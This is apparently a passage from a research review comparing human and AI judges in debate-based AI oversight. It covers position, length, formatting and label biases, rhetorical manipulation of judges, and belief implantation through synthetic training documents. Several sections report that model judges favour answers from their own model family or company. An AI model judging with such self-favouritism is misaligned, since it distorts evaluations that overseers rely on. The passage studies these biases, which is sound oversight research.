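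Carro and colleagues also put one person in a chat room with two models, one assigned the true general belief and the other the false one. They didn't tell the person who or what the other participants were. People's accuracy rose from 50.5 percent to 54.3 percent after the debate and 57.1 percent after the discussion, but neither increase was statistically significant. The accuracy of models with the true belief rose from 83.7 to 98.8 percent after the debate, then fell to 88.4 percent after the discussion. For models with the false belief, it rose from 22.1 to 32.6 percent, then fell to 24.4 percent. Because the two models were assigned opposite beliefs, these results don't show how well a person would do alongside models free to give their own opinions.

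### How much of the title holds up

The researchers tested whether people improved and whether each model improved, but not whether people improved more than models. A significant gain for people and a nonsignificant one for a model can easily come from the same true effect. The published counts allow a rough comparison. The combined group of people gained 10.2 points and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 6.3, a gap of 16.5 points with a margin of error of about 7. Counting the two verdicts on each debate as one raises the margin only to about 9, so this difference is real. The gap between people and GPT-5.2 is 4.6 points, also with a margin of about 7, so the true gap could easily be zero.

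The title is therefore right about the small open models and about Claude Sonnet 4, which did no better after debates in any version where it judged alone. It is wrong about GPT-5.2, whose gain was significant by the researchers' own test (p = 0.044). It is hard to tell whether the remaining models failed to benefit from debates or had too few mistakes to correct.

A judge seems able to benefit from debate even when it is weaker than the debaters. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy on code, logic and mathematics once the weaker judge was above a threshold of ability. Gemini 3 Flash benefited when Gemini 3.1 Pro debated, and Claude Opus 4.5 benefited when Opus 4.6 did. An earlier version of the paper described two kinds of judge that didn't improve. Some summarized the critic's reasoning without engaging with it, and others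 were already as good as the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones.

These results support the difference view, but the differences among models are as large as those between models and people. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 read the same debates with the same instructions and moved in opposite directions when they held false beliefs. A researcher who wants to test a debate format on a model instead of people would first need to check that particular model against people.

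### A fairer comparison

The simplest way to give people and models the same starting point is to use facts unavailable to both, such as events after the models' training ended. Both would begin near 50 percent, and no model would have to simulate a belief. Participants in the main debate group had an average confidence of only 58 before the debate, so most of them had only a hunch to revise.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) paired people with models in the way that a test of AI judges against human judges needs. They asked 391 people for their opinions on three topics, including a universal basic income, before and after reading three online comments. For each person, they gave a model the same comments, the person's first opinion and a persona based on the person's survey answers. The models changed their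 opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts, and the personas had no consistent effect on how well the models matched people. These were questions of opinion, so the study couldn't show whether anyone moved closer to the truth.

A debate version would add two things to a judge swap. Some judges of each kind would answer twice without reading a debate, to measure how much answers change without one. Only some of the models would see their earlier answer. If models changed their answers about as often as the people in Carro and colleagues' study, the experiment would need roughly 390 people, each judging one debate, and as many model verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in improvement.

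Testing how judges give up a firmly held false belief would be harder. Slocum and colleagues implanted such beliefs by training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents that presented a false claim as true. Unless the claim was absurd, the model usually kept believing it even when another model argued against it. A model trained this way may hold its belief more firmly than a person holds a hunch about supersonic aircraft, so researchers would need to match people and models on how strongly they held the belief before the debate.

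## Whether people and models are swayed by the same irrelevant features

A judge can reach the right answer for a bad reason, such as a habit of siding with whoever spoke last. Researchers have documented such habits in people, including courtroom judges. Models are easier to test because they can judge the same debate many times with small changes to the prompt. There is still little evidence about human judges in debates used to supervise AI, and few experiments have given people and models the same material.

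### The last word, and the letter B

*An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on debates from debate.org, a website where two people argued in writing and readers voted. The researchers kept only debates of three to five rounds in which one side led by more than two votes for more convincing arguments. These debates have no known right answer, so accuracy here means agreeing with the readers.

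Across 1,500 debates, GPT-3.5 agreed with the readers on 82.0 percent and GPT-4 on 86.2 percent. Two of the researchers also judged 75 debates each and agreed with the readers on 77.3 and 78.7 percent of them. On the same debates, GPT-3.5 scored 79.7 percent and GPT-4 84.0 percent. The researchers concluded that the models did better than people, but GPT-4's lead over the better-scoring researcher was only four debates.

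The models' scores also depended on what the prompt called the two sides. GPT-3.5 scored 82.0 percent when the labels were A and B, but 72.1 percent when they were 1 and −1. When asked to name the loser instead of the winner, it scored 37.7 percent, worse than chance. GPT-4's scores varied less, ranging from 79.7 to 86.2 percent across the label sets, and it scored 80.9 percent when asked to name the loser.

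In the original data, the side against the motion (Con) spoke last in about 78 percent of debates and won more often than the side in favor (Pro). A model that often picks Con might be favoring that stance, the last speaker, the label given to Con or the place where the prompt lists Con. To separate these possibilities, Liu, Liu and He assembled 1,300 debates, with Pro speaking last in half and Con speaking last in the other half. Each side won half the debates in each group. They then changed the labels and the listing order one at a time.

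- **Listing order.** The prompt ended by asking for one of two labels. When Con's label always came second instead of in random order, GPT-3.5 changed 86 verdicts to Con and 25 to Pro. GPT-4 changed 54 to Con and 6 to Pro. Both models favored the side listed second.
- **Labels.** When the label −1 moved from Con to Pro, GPT-3.5 switched its verdict from Con to Pro in 556 debates and the other way in 33. For GPT-4, the numbers were 166 and 11. Both models also preferred B to A. GPT-3.5 showed little preference between M and N, so the researchers suspected that the bias came from how people conventionally use labels such as A and B.
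- **Speaking order.** With the labels A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 64 percent of the balanced debates and GPT-4 in 55 percent.

The readers also leaned toward the last speaker. In the original data, always picking the last speaker matches their verdicts 67.5 percent of the time. This complicates the models' results, because balancing the debates by the readers' verdicts doesn't remove a lean that the models and readers share.

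Suppose a judge picks the last speaker exactly as often as the readers do, but disagrees with them in 16 percent of debates, half in each direction. Out of 100 ordinary debates, the readers pick the last speaker in 67.5, and the judge agrees in 59.5 of those, or 88 percent. The readers pick the other speaker in the remaining 32.5, and the judge picks the last speaker in 8 of those, or 25 percent. A balanced set gives the two groups equal weight, so this judge would pick the last speaker about 56 percent of the time.

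GPT-4's 55 percent is therefore about what we would expect from a judge that favored the last speaker as much as the readers did, while GPT-3.5's 64 percent is clearly higher. Neither figure shows whether favoring the last speaker was a mistake, because that speaker can answer the opponent without facing a reply and may often have argued better as a result.

Even after the researchers randomized both the labels and the listing order, GPT-3.5 was biased toward Pro and GPT-4 toward Con. In a small trial, asking GPT-3.5 to explain its reasoning before naming a winner seemed to add a bias toward Pro that offset its preference for the side listed second, so a fairer-looking total could have hidden two opposing biases.

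### Length and position in the story debates

While trying to improve their debaters, Khan and colleagues found that their model judge favored longer arguments. Debaters that revised their arguments after criticism won more often, but they also wrote more, so the researchers couldn't tell which change had helped. They ran a tournament in which Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo wrote arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Debaters did better as their arguments got longer.

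A longer argument has room for more evidence, so this tournament doesn't show by itself that padding wins debates. But from their own reading, the researchers thought the judge favored longer arguments even when they were worse. They didn't run the same test on people. In one of their human experiments, arguments were 80 to 110 words in some debates and 300 to 350 in others, but both sides of a debate always wrote at the same length, so the experiment couldn't show whether people favor the side that writes more.

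Position bias was measured in human and model judges on the same 47 questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest bias. GPT-4-Turbo and people were similarly biased when they read a debate, but people were more biased than GPT-4-Turbo when given only the question and the two answers. GPT-4-Turbo's confidence was a poor indicator of its bias, since it was sometimes more than 98 percent confident even when swapping the sides reversed its verdict.

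Researchers inferred from a less direct result that people and models respond to different qualities in an argument. They used model judges to rate debaters on the Elo scale, which measures chess players' skill from their wins and losses. One version of Claude 2.1 scored 79 and one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo scored −60, so the first should win about 69 percent of debates against the second. Yet human judges' results were very similar whether they judged debates between copies of the first or copies of the second. However, people never judged the two debaters against each other.

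### Length and formatting in newer models

A 2026 paper by Sadman Kabir Soumik, which shares the title *Judging the Judges* with the 2024 paper on judges that mark answers, measured several biases in five later models. The models compared pairs of written answers, not debates. In most pairs neither answer was better, so an unbiased judge would have called a tie. To test for length bias, Soumik paired an answer with an expanded version about 2.8 times as long that elaborated but added no new facts. To test for formatting bias, he paired two answers with the same content, one of which used headings, bullet points and similar markup.

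Each score in the table is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which the judge preferred the other answer.

| Judge | Longer answer | Formatted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

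Each length score comes from 50 pairs, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could easily be chance, though the other models' larger preferences for longer answers are unlikely to be. All five models could still recognize when length was useful. When the short answer was truncated and left out real content, they chose the complete one at least 88 percent of the time.

Soumik reports negligible position bias, with scores of 0.04 or less, but measured it by showing models the same answer twice. A model that detects the repetition can call a tie. Position bias has shrunk in some settings, but Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in Han and Kim's study and the small open models in Carro and colleagues' debates still showed it in close contests between different answers, which are a harder test.

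For formatting, Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted answer 57 percent of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it between 73 and 97 percent of the time. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the people at 53 percent. Two annotators are a very small sample, but they judged the same pairs as the models. Asking a model to reason step by step reduced its preference for formatting without removing it, from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4.

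### Rhetorical tricks and human judges

Gefei Liu and colleagues ran the largest test of such tricks on people, using detective stories. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bed during a dinner party. One debater accuses Fiona Duncan, whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy coat has large pockets. Fiona did it, and the colonel's coat had been hanging in a closet since he arrived. The judges hadn't read the story, so they knew only what the debaters told them.

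Each debate had six turns. Both sides presented some facts, then made their accusations, then gave rebuttals. The researchers had language models argue one plain debate for each of four stories. They then produced 64 altered versions by having a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal, while the other side's words stayed unchanged. They used four manipulations, applying each to the right side in some versions and to the wrong side in others:

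- **Anchoring** organizes the later arguments around facts from that side's opening.
- **Fallacies** are flawed forms of reasoning, such as a false choice between two options or a distorted version of the opponent's claim.
- **Jargon** adds legal or forensic terms that contribute no evidence.
- **Length** adds words and detail.

Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus for naming the culprit's side. Side A always spoke first.

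| Side using a manipulation | Participants | Share who chose side A |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 72 | 70.8% |
| Side A | 148 | 66.9% |
| Side B | 149 | 49.7% |

Moving the manipulation from side A to side B lowered side A's share by 17.2 points. The published effect is half that difference, 8.6 points (95 percent interval 2.9 to 14.2), and represents the average shift toward the manipulated side.

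This average combines unequal effects for the two sides. Compared with the plain debates, side A lost about 21 points when B used manipulation but gained nothing when A used it. Only 72 people judged plain debates, so a gain of several points for side A is still possible. Side A was also already well ahead, so it had fewer people left to win over. Still, the evidence is stronger that manipulation helps a side that is behind than that it helps both sides equally.

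The estimates for the separate manipulations ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length. Each is based on the 72 to 76 people who saw that manipulation, and none was statistically significant alone. The differences between them could easily be due to chance, so the results don't show which manipulations swayed people more. The researchers also gave the wordier side an additional supporting reason, so some people in the length test may have responded to that reason and not to the extra words.

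Participants were poor at spotting the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55 percent of those who had read a manipulated debate reported noticing bias, but so did 49 percent of those who had read a plain one. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for everyone else. Gefei Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing the manipulation may help people discount it. But the question came after the verdict, so people may instead have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

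People who had judged or taken part in debates were no more accurate than those who had not, and those most familiar with detective stories did somewhat worse than those least familiar with them. People who rated their confidence at six or seven out of seven were right less than half the time.

### Who spoke first

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any of the manipulations. People were right 63 percent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. In the plain debates, the gap was wider, 75 percent versus 32 percent.

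However, the speaking order never changed within a story. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so comparing the two orders also means comparing different pairs of stories. The stories differed greatly in difficulty. Among people who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72 percent for a story about a missing quarterback to 29 percent for one about a stolen briefcase. The culprit's accuser spoke first in the quarterback story and second in the briefcase story. People may have favored the first speaker, or the stories in which the culprit's accuser spoke first may have been easier. To find out, the researchers would have to run each story in both orders.

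The paper's appendix lists how six models judged the same four plain debates, which allows a small comparison between judges. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5.4.

| Plain debates | People right | Models right |
|---|---|---|
| Culprit's accuser spoke first (two stories) | 24 of 32 (75%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| Culprit's accuser spoke second (two stories) | 13 of 40 (32%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
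| All four stories | 37 of 72 (51%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |

People and models were about equally accurate, but they tended to be right about different stories. People chose the first speaker 71 percent of the time, while models did so 38 percent of the time. Both read the same debates, so this gap can't be explained just by one set of stories being easier. It could come from opposite preferences about speaking order, or from weighing the clues in particular stories differently.

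Four debates are too few to decide between these explanations. The models' preference matches the earlier preference of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for the last speaker, since the side that spoke second in these debates also spoke last. People's preference is less consistent across studies, because readers on debate.org favored the side that spoke last.

### Why the altered debates don't allow a fair comparison

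The appendix also lists the six models' verdicts on the 64 altered debates, 384 in total. In 97 cases, the verdict differed from the same model's verdict on the plain version, always toward the manipulated side. By the measure that gave 8.6 points for people, the models moved 25 points. That is about three times as large a shift, but it doesn't necessarily mean that models are three times as easy to manipulate.

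That conclusion would be wrong because the researchers used these same verdicts to choose the debates. They kept an altered debate only if at least one of the six models moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away from it. Otherwise, they generated another version and tried again. In every debate in the final set, at least one model would therefore have moved in the expected direction even if the manipulation had no real effect.

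Suppose the manipulations do nothing, but each model has a 10 percent chance of changing its verdict on any rewritten debate, and three models start on each side. A draft passes if all three models already on the manipulated side stay there (a 73 percent chance) and at least one of the other three joins them (a 27 percent chance). About one draft in five would pass. After enough attempts, the researchers would have 64 debates with about 71 changed verdicts, all toward the manipulated side. The real total of 97 is higher, but noise and selection alone could produce much of it.

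The result for people doesn't have this flaw, because human verdicts didn't influence which debates the researchers kept. But the debates were chosen for their effect on models, and a random sample of altered debates might sway people less. Gefei Liu and colleagues preregistered a test of whether people and models differ, but left the analysis out of the paper because they considered it less central.

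A fair version would show people and models every draft, or use one group of models to choose the debates and a different group to judge them. It would also have each model judge the plain debates several times, to measure how often its verdict changes on the same debate.

### Holding on to a first opinion

A judge may also favor a side before the debate starts. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested this with a single AI answer instead of a debate. They gave 106 people 48 hard questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated the probability of each of two answers, then revised their estimates after seeing GPT-4's answer, and again after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. The researchers had told participants that GPT-4 was right most of the time, and it was right on 75 percent of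 the questions.

After their research, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, although less so than when it was right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. A thorough search that finds no objection is some evidence that an answer is correct, but non-experts often didn't know what would count as an objection. People's final answers were right on about 74 percent of questions, no better than if they had accepted every answer from GPT-4.

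Half of the participants also received research suggestions from GPT-4, but the suggestions didn't help overall. Experts who reviewed the suggestions for GPT-4's wrong answers thought only 39 percent were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues was closer to debate. In it, 192 people answered questions with help from GPT-3.5, and half also saw arguments the model wrote for both answers. Those who saw the arguments were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for those who didn't and 75 percent for GPT-3.5 alone.

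In most debate experiments, judges don't know which answer the AI would have given if left to choose. In practice they might know or guess, and then they would lean toward that answer from the start, as people leaned toward GPT-4. The researchers recommend testing debate with judges who have first been shown the AI's own answer.

Model judges can also be hard to persuade. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) had five models judge debates on questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and matters of taste. The judges tended to keep their initial position, whichever models were debating. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the questions have no agreed answer. None of the studies cited here measured this tendency in people and models with the same questions and the same starting confidence.

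### Which biases people and models share

| Feature | People | Models | Did both judge the same material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the prompt | Small in story debates | Small to severe, depending on the model | Yes, on 47 questions |
| Speaking order | First speaker favored in detective debates, last speaker on debate.org | Last speaker favored in both | Yes, but only four plain debates suit a direct comparison |
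| Formatting | Slight preference at most | Strong preference in four of five | Yes, but only two people and no debates |
| Length | Suggestive effect, with an extra reason added | Strong in some models and absent in others | Not in a fair test |
| Jargon, fallacies and anchoring | Clear effect only when combined with length | Unknown, because of the selection | Not in a fair test |
| Labels such as B and −1 | Not tested | Strong in GPT-3.5, weaker in GPT-4 | No |

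Persuasive rhetoric is the irrelevant feature most likely to sway both people and models. Researchers chose the altered detective debates by their effect on models, and the debates also swayed people. This evidence is indirect, because people never saw the rejected drafts, which might have swayed them just as much. People and models differ most clearly in how they respond to formatting, and they may also differ in how they respond to speaking order.

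Some of these differences matter less than others when a model replaces a human judge, because they are easier to control. Researchers can cancel much of the effect of labels and listing order by running each debate again with them swapped, and can limit length and remove formatting before anyone reads the arguments. Rhetoric is harder to control because a technical term may be jargon in one argument but the most exact word available in another, so someone would have to judge the argument before deciding what to remove.

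## What disagreement shows when no right answer is known

Many debates are about questions with no known right answer, such as whether a government should raise the tax on fuel. Researchers can compare a model's verdict on such a question with people's verdicts, but they can't check either against the truth. If the two disagree, the model may be biased, the people may be biased, or the few people who judged that debate may have had unusual opinions. Collecting many human verdicts on each item can rule out the last explanation. Sternlicht and colleagues had 15 verdicts for each debate speech, while Han and Kim had only one for each pair of chatbot answers.

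### Rating debate speeches

Sternlicht and colleagues used 631 speeches that IBM had collected to evaluate Project Debater, a system it built to debate people. The speeches average about 600 words and argue for positions on 76 topics. Expert human debaters delivered 152 of them. Computer programs produced the rest, for example by generating text with GPT-2, an early language model, or by stringing together short arguments that people had written. Crowdworkers rated how strongly they agreed that each speech was a good opening speech for its side, without knowing where it came from.

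The researchers then replaced one person in each pair of raters with a model. The original pairs had agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.24. Several of the 23 models matched that level, and Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more closely than people agreed with one another.

A kappa of 0.24 is an easy standard to meet. Suppose each person's rating combines an opinion most people share with a personal component. If we treat kappa as a correlation, which is roughly right here, the shared opinion accounts for 24 percent of the variation in one person's ratings. A model could match this level of agreement even if only 24 percent of the variation in its ratings followed the shared opinion and the other 76 percent came from a consistent bias. Averaging 15 people's ratings raises the shared portion to about 83 percent because their personal differences largely cancel out.

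The researchers therefore also compared each model with the average of all 15 ratings, using Kendall's tau. This statistic measures how similarly two judges rank the same items. If C is the number of pairs of items that both judges put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Identical rankings give a tau of 1, unrelated rankings give about 0, and reversed rankings give −1. Sternlicht and colleagues used a version that allows for ties. GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 0.66. If there were no ties, that score would mean it ordered about 83 percent of pairs as people did. The reasoning model o3 scored 0.53. Combining the 15 strongest models gave the same score as GPT-4.1 alone, which suggests that the models differed from people in similar ways.

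One of those differences was that the stronger models gave lower scores than people did, especially to speeches written by computer programs. The gap could be almost two points out of five, as in the earlier GPT-2 example. The researchers suggested that strong models separate good speeches from bad ones more decisively, and that averaging several people's ratings smooths out extremes. But averaging can't explain the gap, because it narrows the spread of the ratings without raising their mean.

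The models' harsher ratings may have been justified. One GPT-2 speech discusses what a state should do if "the cost of fuel exceeds the cost of fuel". People gave GPT-2's speeches more than 3 out of 5 on average, even though IBM had used deliberately bad speeches to screen out careless raters. Each speech had 15 ratings, so a few unusual raters can't account for that average. People and models applied different standards, but the ratings don't show which was better.

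### Who preferred the GPT-4.1 speeches

In the comparison by Sternlicht and colleagues, five models preferred GPT-4.1's speeches to those of expert human debaters: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5-32B, o3-mini and GPT-4.1 mini. Humans did not rate GPT-4.1's 152 speeches, so the result shows what models prefer, not that GPT-4.1 debates better than experts.

GPT-4.1 may have argued better, but it also had an advantage in presentation. The human speeches were transcripts of people talking in real time, while GPT-4.1 wrote in paragraphs with an opening, three arguments and a summary. When the researchers grouped the reasons Llama gave for its scores, GPT-4.1's speeches stood out as the most coherent and clear. Structure is a merit in an opening speech, but a speech that sounds well organized live can look untidy in a transcript.

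Bias is another possible explanation. OpenAI made GPT-4.1 and two of the judges, but the judges from Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba had the same preference, so a bias toward models from the judge's own company can't fully explain it. All five judges might still be biased toward model-written text in general. Researchers could test this by collecting human ratings, which would mean 2,280 ratings at 15 per speech. If people preferred GPT-4.1 by a similar margin, such a bias wouldn't be needed to explain the judges' preference. Researchers could test the effect of presentation separately by having someone tidy the human transcripts without changing the arguments.

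### Whether models favor their own family's text

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful recent measurement of favoritism. It used four families of open models from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared the answers from every pair of families in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. No model judged its own answers, so the study measures favoritism toward a family.

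A judge may support its own family's answers more than the others' because it favors them or because they are better. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62 percent of the available support, counting a tie as half a win, and gave the other families' answers an average of 46 percent, a gap of 16 points. Yi's judge showed no gap. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four families' and Yi's were the weakest, so the difference in quality could have widened Qwen's gap and hidden favoritism by Yi's judge. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared the support that each family's answers received from different judges.

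| Family of the answers | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

(Llama's difference is 3.4 before rounding.) Every model family did better with its own judge, by 6.7 points on average (95 percent interval, 5.3 to 8.4). In 55 percent of cases, the judge changed its choice when the answers swapped places. The researchers counted those cases as ties, which hides any preference the judge had, so judges' true preference for their own family may be larger.

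Two people also labeled a sample of 400 comparisons without knowing which models had written the answers, and they agreed on 266. Adjusting for the choices they agreed on didn't reduce the estimated family preference, so quality that these people could see doesn't explain it. On average, a judge assigned about twice as much probability to each word or word fragment in its own family's answers as in other families' answers. Adjusting for this familiarity reduced the estimated preference by 61 percent. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the preference, since text from the same family could be familiar and appealing for some other reason.

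In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, ten models rated sets of story constraints that they had selected from a common list, so the sets had no writing style. The judges didn't favor their own selections when they didn't know who had made them, which is consistent with the familiarity explanation. But they gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own and lower scores to those labeled as another's, whether or not the labels were true. A judge could therefore favor a debater for its style, or because the prompt identifies the debater.

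Some apparent favoritism is poor judging. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge that can't solve a question may choose its own wrong answer for that reason, and might have accepted another model's wrong answer as readily. After they corrected for this, only 51 percent of earlier self-preference findings remained statistically significant. The size of the effect also depends on the material. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that models trained to have different characters scored the same stories differently, but favored stories from their own model family only slightly.

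None of this explains the ratings of GPT-4.1's speeches, because Awuni and colleagues used no human-written answers and so couldn't detect a general preference for model-written text.

### Five model judges and 4,000 human votes

Han and Kim compared pairs of chatbot answers, not debates. Their study is still useful here because it used recent judges and had a 2025 human vote for each of its 4,000 comparisons among nine chatbots. If a judge's choice changed with the order of the answers, the researchers recorded a tie.

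| Judge | Kappa with the voters | Kendall's tau with the voters' ranking | Pairs of chatbots in the voters' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 of 36 |

The median kappa was 0.22. Han and Kim kept only votes that named a winner, so every tie by a judge counted as a disagreement, which makes this figure look worse than it otherwise might. If the votes were split evenly between the two positions, Sonnet agreed with the voter in about 64 percent of the comparisons in which it picked a winner, and Luna in about 54 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses.

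The median tau was 0.67. Before collecting the main verdicts, the researchers had predicted that it would be above 0.8 despite low kappas. Earlier work had found that model judges can be wrong about many individual comparisons and still rank systems well.

The researchers then checked how many verdicts each judge needed to reliably reproduce the voters' preference on 23 pairs of chatbots where that preference was clear. For Haiku and Flash-Lite, 25 verdicts were enough for 22 pairs. The human votes were less steady, and 25 of them were enough for only 15 pairs. Sonnet failed on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16 at every sample size up to 100 verdicts. More verdicts from these three judges would probably not have helped, because they differed from the voters consistently rather than at random.

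### Requiring two judges to agree

When researchers have no human verdicts, they often check a result by repeating the test with a model from another company. Han and Kim tested this method with their three cheapest judges on the same 23 pairs of chatbots. A judge's preference within a pair counted as a conclusion only if it was statistically significant.

| Judges | Conclusions reached | Conclusions that matched the voters |
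|---|---|---|
| Haiku alone | 23 | 22 |
| Flash-Lite alone | 23 | 22 |
| Luna alone | 14 | 7 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring two judges to agree raised the average share of conclusions that matched the voters from 80 to 90 percent. All of the improvement came from discarding Luna's errors. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite did not help, because both differed from the voters on the same pair of chatbots. Adding Luna to either of them also left 15 of the 23 pairs of chatbots without a conclusion.

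Disagreement between two judges can therefore reveal that one is poor, but both can also agree and be wrong. Without human votes, a researcher also wouldn't know which judge to discard. Han and Kim recommend collecting a small set of human labels to find out which judge suits the task. All their model judging cost about $157, so a few hundred human labels could easily cost more.

### Preferences for particular companies

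Some of the judges' disagreements with voters depended on who had made the chatbot. Han and Kim gave each chatbot 100 points for a win, 50 for a tie and none for a loss, then compared its average score from each judge with its average from voters on the same answers.

| Judge and its maker | Anthropic's chatbots | Google's chatbots | OpenAI's chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus (Anthropic) | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 |
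| Sonnet (Anthropic) | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 |
| Haiku (Anthropic) | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 |
| Flash-Lite (Google) | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 |
| Luna (OpenAI) | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 |

Only three of the five judges fit the pattern of favoring their own company. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite scored their maker's chatbots higher than voters did. Haiku scored its maker's chatbots lower than voters did, and Luna's strongest preference was for Anthropic's chatbots.

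Each number is a difference between a judge and the voters, so bias in either could produce it. Voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine chatbots, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. The judges may have favored a related model, or the voters may have undervalued it. Han and Kim suggest that larger models might give more weight to correctness and less to presentation than casual voters do, but they can't test this with their data.

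The company behind Chatbot Arena published a larger comparison of judges in a post titled *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 2026). It found that models preferred their own responses 70 percent more often than people did. Han and Kim report that twelve models judged 1,460 comparisons from 2026, and that most favored their own answers and those of related models. The judges also agreed with one another far more often than with the human voter. When all twelve chose the same answer, the voter had chosen it only 60.6 percent of the time.

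### Shared bias or unusual votes

Han and Kim found a similar pattern. Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite all picked a winner in 2,351 comparisons, and all three disagreed with the voter in 15.8 percent of them. If their disagreements had been unrelated, this would have happened in only 3.5 percent. This suggests that the models share a bias, though with only one vote for each comparison, the cause could also be users who voted carelessly or had unusual tastes.

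Suppose voters choose the answer most readers prefer in 85 percent of comparisons, and three faultless judges choose it every time. All three judges will disagree with the voter in the other 15 percent. If their disagreements were independent, all three would disagree in only about 0.3 percent of comparisons (0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15). The judges would therefore seem to share a serious bias even though they have none.

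Real judges also make separate mistakes. Let v be the share of unusual votes, and let e be the chance that a judge independently picks the answer most readers reject. All three judges then disagree with the voter in a share of comparisons equal to

v(1 − e)³ + (1 − v)e³.

With v = 0.25 and e = 0.15, this comes to 15.6 percent. Each judge disagrees with the voter 32.5 percent of the time, so if their disagreements were unrelated, all three would disagree with the voter in 0.325³ = 3.4 percent of cases. These values of v and e are invented, but they reproduce both published figures almost exactly without assuming any shared bias.

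Now suppose that every vote matches what most readers prefer, but a shared bias points all three judges to the other answer in a quarter of the comparisons. Each judge also departs from this shared view 15 percent of the time. The formula is the same, except that v now stands for the share of comparisons affected by the bias, so the results are again 15.6 and 3.4 percent. We can't tell from the two published percentages which explanation is right, or how to divide the disagreements between them.

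Han and Kim found two signs that unusual votes account for much of the pattern. First, averaging many votes reduces the effect of unusual ones, and when the results were averaged for each of the 23 pairs of chatbots, the judges shared only one conclusion that differed from the voters'. Second, joint disagreements were rarer when voters had a stronger preference between the two chatbots. But some shared biases would average out too. If all the judges liked answers with tables, and both chatbots used tables equally often, many individual verdicts would be wrong but the overall comparison would still be fair.

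The company preferences suggest that judges and voters also differ systematically. All five judges scored the chatbots from Mistral and Alibaba 3 to 19 points lower than voters did. Each figure averages at least 870 comparisons, too many for a few strange votes to matter. Random votes pull every chatbot's score toward an even split, but this should have little effect on these two, which ranked near the middle, fifth and sixth of nine. The judges therefore seem to share a preference about these chatbots that the voters don't have, though either group could be mistaken.

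### Agreement among people as a benchmark

How often two people agree about the same answers would show whether a quarter of the votes could be unusual. If a quarter are (v = 0.25), two voters will both side with most readers in 0.75² = 56.25 percent of comparisons and both go against them in 0.25² = 6.25 percent, so they will agree 62.5 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.25. The judges' median of 0.22 would then be close to human level. If only 10 percent of votes are unusual, two voters will agree 82 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.64, and every judge would be well below human level.

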